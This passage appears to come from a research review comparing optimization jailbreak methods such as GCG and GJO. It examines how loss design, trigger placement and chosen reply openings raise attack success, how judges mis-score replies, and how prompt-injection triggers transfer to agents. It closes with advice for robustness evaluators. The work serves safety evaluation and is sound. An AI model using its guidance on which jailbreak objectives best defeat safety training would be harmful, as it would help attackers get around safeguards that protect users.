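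Changing the loss brought no consistent gain. The version closest to GJO's shorter loss stops penalizing a token once its probability passes 60%. It scored slightly lower than the basic search when each trigger was optimized on one request, but about 1.5 times as high when each was optimized on ten requests at once, which is closer to the setup of Yang and colleagues. More natural openings scored about 2.9 times as high in that setting.

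Because this loss drops tokens that are already likely, while GJO drops those that come late, it doesn't directly test the token tail constraint. In the earlier tea example, the search would still try to raise the probability of the unlikely line break. But on Gemma-3, as in GJO's ablation, the mismatch between the prescribed and natural openings seems to matter more than the exact form of the loss.

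### Trigger position

GJO also moves the trigger from after the request to before it, and the main results do not show how much this contributes. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG in both positions on five open models, with 100 requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Neither position was better overall. Against the model they were optimized on, triggers placed before the request succeeded more often for Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%), but less often for Mistral (71% against 94%) and Llama-2 (35% against 40%).

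Transfer was similarly mixed, with one clear exception on Vicuna. Triggers from the other four models reached an ASR of 48% to 54% on Vicuna if they were placed before the request during the search, but 15% to 25% if they were placed after it. When Eddoubi and colleagues moved this second group in front of the request, the ASR of each set rose by 36 to 49 percentage points. Position alone could therefore explain much of GJO's lead on Vicuna, where GJO raised the ASR from about 18% to more than 80%.

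A large effect across all targets is unlikely, though, because Yang and colleagues found little difference between the positions under a full loss. That does not rule out a large effect on Vicuna.

### A later comparison with a smaller gap

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested GCG and GJO in *Breadth Beats Depth*, with Llama-2 as the source. They kept the same split of HarmBench requests and the same judge, but shortened the triggers from 100 tokens to 20 and replaced Llama-3 and GPT-4 among the targets with Mistral-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GCG averaged 52.5% and GJO 59.1%, a gap of about 7 points, compared with 29 in the original test. GCG beat GJO on both new targets, by 10 points on Mistral and 3 on Gemini.

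The change in targets is only part of the reason. Five targets appear in both studies, and the averages over these five are as follows:

| Study | GCG | GJO |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 26.9 | 65.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 49.0 | 60.3 |

GJO's result held up fairly well, but GCG did much better than before. The shorter triggers probably didn't help GCG, since Yang and colleagues found that triggers of 100 tokens worked better than those of 20 or 50 for both methods.

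The prompt is a more plausible explanation. An appendix by Xiao and colleagues shows a single template for testing triggers, with the trigger before the request and an instruction on how to begin the reply after it. They don't say that every method used this template, but they don't describe another one for GCG. Their sample replies also suggest that GCG used it, because Qwen2, Vicuna and Yi all begin with the prescribed opening when given a GCG trigger. In the example that Yang and colleagues give, none of the target models did so under GCG.

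If GCG did use the template, it had GJO's opening instruction and trigger position, and the loss was the main remaining difference between the methods. Most of GJO's original lead would then come from the prompt layout, which is easy to add to any attack, and the loss would account for the remaining 11 points on the shared targets. The ablation suggests a smaller effect for Llama-2 triggers, where shortening the loss made almost no difference.

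Xiao and colleagues mainly studied how to spend the search steps. They replaced one 500-step search with ten 30-step searches, then continued the four most promising for another 50 steps each. When choosing among the triggers, they gave extra weight to the requests with the highest losses. GCG's average rose to 69.7% and GJO's to 71.6%, so the choice of objective made little difference with this broader search. They also report results with Yi as the source model, but they describe the standard deviations in the caption as placeholders still to be filled in, so those figures deserve little weight.

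## What follows for measuring a model's robustness?

An attack success rate depends on the attack as well as the model. If GCG fails because its loss targeted an unnatural reply, the failure is weak evidence of the model's safety. A failed search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search was likely to find a working trigger if one existed.

### The same models under other objectives

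Zhu and colleagues raised GCG's attack success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80% by changing only the prescribed openings of the model's replies. They collected candidate openings from models without refusal training. For each candidate, they measured its probability under the attacked model, then forced the model to begin with it 25 times and counted how many of the finished replies a judge rated harmful. In this experiment, the search generated the whole 40-token prompt instead of adding a trigger to the request.

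| Attacked model | Usual opening | Chosen opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.1 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 | 51.2 |

The new openings also changed how the models rank. With the usual opening, Llama-3 seems much safer than Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, but with the new ones it is the easiest of the four models to jailbreak.

Zhu and colleagues also ran GCG with the trigger in its normal place, after the request, and doubled its length from 20 to 40 tokens. With the usual opening, the ASR stayed at about 17% on Llama-3.1 and fell from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2. With the chosen openings, it rose by about 9 percentage points on both. An evaluator who tried only the usual opening could easily have taken the lack of improvement as a sign of robustness. The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the results, which may overstate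 the method's success, but the gains also appeared with three other judges.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the prescribed opening in *NonTextual Target Attack*. Their search alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the numerical representation of the model's current reply to make a safety classifier more likely to rate it unsafe, with a penalty for moving far from the reply's meaning. The second adjusts the trigger to move the model's output towards this altered reply. The goal therefore changes along with the model's replies, much as in Geisler and colleagues' method.

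After 100 steps per request, this attack averaged a 96.8% success rate on five open models. On Llama-3 it reached 97% according to the HarmBench classifier, the judge that Yang and colleagues used, against 24% for GCG and 17% for AdvPrefix. At their default settings, GCG reached 41% and AdvPrefix 74%, so a comparison at 100 steps alone would have suggested that better openings don't help. The new attack also updates its triggers differently from GCG, so its objective may not explain all of its lead. Either way, GCG's 24% badly understated how vulnerable Llama-3 was.

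The triggers also transferred somewhat better than GCG's. Their attack success rate was between 20% and 35% on Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, where GCG's was at most 19%.

### An opening that is unnatural even for harmless requests

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, tested how well the usual opening suits different models on a harmless request. They asked for a blog post about a programming library and measured each model's loss on a reply that begins "Sure, here's a blog post". The losses differed widely, so the opening favours some models over others. Many versions with extra safety training had extremely high losses. Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because the safety training used examples with similar affirmative openings. If GCG fails on such a model, the model can look more robust than it is.

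Avoiding the phrase does stop GCG, but it protects only against attackers who insist on that phrase, and they can easily choose another. For example, Beyer and colleagues note that R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the usual openings. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies.

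Yang and colleagues did not test models of this kind, so it is unclear whether an opening instruction would be enough to expose their weaknesses. Evaluators could run the check with a harmless request before any GCG experiment, since it requires no attack and very little computing.

### Set-up and sampling error

Even with a fixed objective, small technical choices change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 requests and varied details that papers often leave out, such as the template that formats the conversation, the filter for tokens a user could not type, and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation) and was 47% without one. On Llama-2, leaving out an invisible space token the model writes before every reply cut the ASR from 91% to 63%.

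In these rates, a request counts as broken if the trigger worked at any step of the search. Zhu and colleagues' GCG baseline reached just 17% on the same Llama-3.1 model, but they tested only the trigger with the lowest loss, used a stricter judge and chose other requests. Both results are hard to interpret without a description of how each team counted successes.

Small samples add further uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval accounts only for the choice of requests. When one trigger is used for all requests, as in GJO, the result also depends on luck in the search, and testing more requests does not reduce that uncertainty. With three searches, a standard 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. For GJO's 13.5 ± 4.9 on GPT-4, with Llama-3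 as the source model, the interval is roughly 1% to 26%. The much larger gains on Vicuna and Qwen2 are well outside this kind of error.

### What is a success worth?

Collecting more data does not correct a judge's bias. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 88% and Claude to about 79%, a highly significant difference. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not significant. In a test with over five million replies, two widely used judges gave success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and by almost nothing for others.

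A judge may also count replies that would help nobody. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported ASR of 43% on GPT-4, which another team had achieved by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues therefore built a judge that scores content:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

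Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal. On 1,361 replies rated by humans, this judge's scores were 0.012 too high on average, compared with 0.484 for string matching.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers, as well as GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

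In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless topics such as school mathematics, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. The "jailbreak tax" is (B − J) / B, where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems. Under PAIR the tax was about 91%, so about 8% of the jailbroken model's answers were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little.

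ASR was not correlated with the tax. GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR, succeeded about equally often on the mathematics problems but had very different taxes. Nikolić and colleagues also tested existing safety training by rewording problems to mention weapons or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of these problems, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%.

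These findings matter for GJO because it controls how the reply begins. Yang and colleagues present this control as an advantage, but a prescribed opening is not evidence of the quality of the rest. In one of their examples, Llama-2 begins as prescribed, gives a generic first step, and later resorts to a broad description.

The HarmBench classifier has a mixed record with such replies. Souly and colleagues found it almost unbiased, with scores only 0.013 too high on average. But Zhu and colleagues labeled 800 replies to GCG attacks by hand and found that existing judges, including the HarmBench classifier, overestimated the ASR on newer models. On Gemma-2, the true rate was about 10% and the worst estimate was nearly 40%. In one case, the HarmBench classifier labeled as unsafe a reply that announced a tutorial on the requested topic and then stopped.

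The two studies probably disagree because Souly and colleagues used replies from older models, which seldom give the prescribed opening but then withhold the answer. GJO's source ASR of 85% on Llama-3 may therefore be too high, and its rates on Llama-2 and Vicuna are probably more reliable. The comparison with GCG could also be skewed, because GCG's triggers rarely make target models begin as prescribed, so GCG would benefit less from a judge that gives too much credit for the opening.

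However, an attack that controls the opening of a reply can still produce a substantive answer. Zhu and colleagues had a judge compare the replies that followed their chosen openings with those of a model without refusal training. The judge preferred the jailbroken model's reply 30% to 50% of the time, compared with about 10% for ordinary GCG. GJO takes its openings from HarmBench without selecting them for completeness. Even with their chosen openings, Zhu and colleagues saw no seriously harmful information that was not already on the internet.

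### Newer models and adapted attacks

GJO's target models date from 2023 and 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides some evidence on newer ones. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG triggers that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models, using 20 pairs of a user's task and a hidden instruction. The figures are success rates in percent.

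| Model | Trigger made for one task | Trigger made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The triggers kept much of their effect within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it elsewhere, though a little remained on Gemini. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better between similar models.

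It does not show how GJO would do on these models, because Hofer and colleagues did not test GJO. Their version of GCG still aimed for a prescribed sentence in which the agent announces the unwanted action. The difference in task could also matter. GJO's opening instruction is part of the user's own message, which a model normally follows. In prompt injection, the instruction would be part of untrusted data, and GPT-5 tended to ignore hidden text that tried to override the user's task.

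The study has an advantage over most jailbreak research because a program checked whether the agent had carried out the action. It also shows that language model judges can be unreliable. When one judged attacks on Qwen3-4B from the agent's first response, only 52% of the attacks it rated successful had worked.

Near-zero transfer to GPT-5 does not show that the model is robust. Hofer and colleagues also attacked it with TAP, which needs no gradients and rewrites the hidden text in response to the agent's behaviour. TAP's best success rate on GPT-5 was 4.7%, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG triggers. An attacker can also try more than once, and over four independent attempts TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 task pairs in the main test.

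Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary jailbreaks. Most of their 37 jailbreaks scored poorly, but choosing the best one for each request gave average scores of at least 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B. The true averages are probably lower, because taking the highest of 37 scores tends to select responses that the judge overrated. Still, a model can resist most known jailbreaks and be vulnerable to at least one of them on nearly every request.

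A low ASR can also come from a filter outside the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, can detect their triggers if it checks the prompt in chunks. Such a filter helps a deployed system without making the model itself safer, and it may miss other triggers. When Huang and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Llama-3, GCG's ASR fell from 24% to 5%, while the ASR of their own attack stayed at 97%.

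### Recommendations for evaluators

The evidence supports five practices for anyone who wants to measure a model's robustness with optimization jailbreaks:

- Use several objectives, including one with openings that suit the attacked model and one with no prescribed opening. Give each enough steps to work, and add an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Report the best result as well as the average, because an attacker would use whatever works.
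- Test the prompt wording alone. For GJO, this means sending the request and the opening instruction without a trigger. Otherwise the search may get credit for what the wording achieved, as the TROPT experiments showed for a handwritten template.
- Repeat each search and report intervals that reflect both the number of requests and the variation between searches. State whether a success means one attempt or the best of many. Beyer and colleagues accept that as few as 50 requests can reveal a large effect, but such a sample cannot rank two similar models.
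- Report weak and strong targets separately, since an average over both can hide how little the strong ones changed.
- Use a judge that scores content, and check its verdicts by hand whenever the attack or the model is new. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 replies. Harmless questions with known answers, which the model has learned to refuse, can show whether the jailbroken model still gives correct answers.
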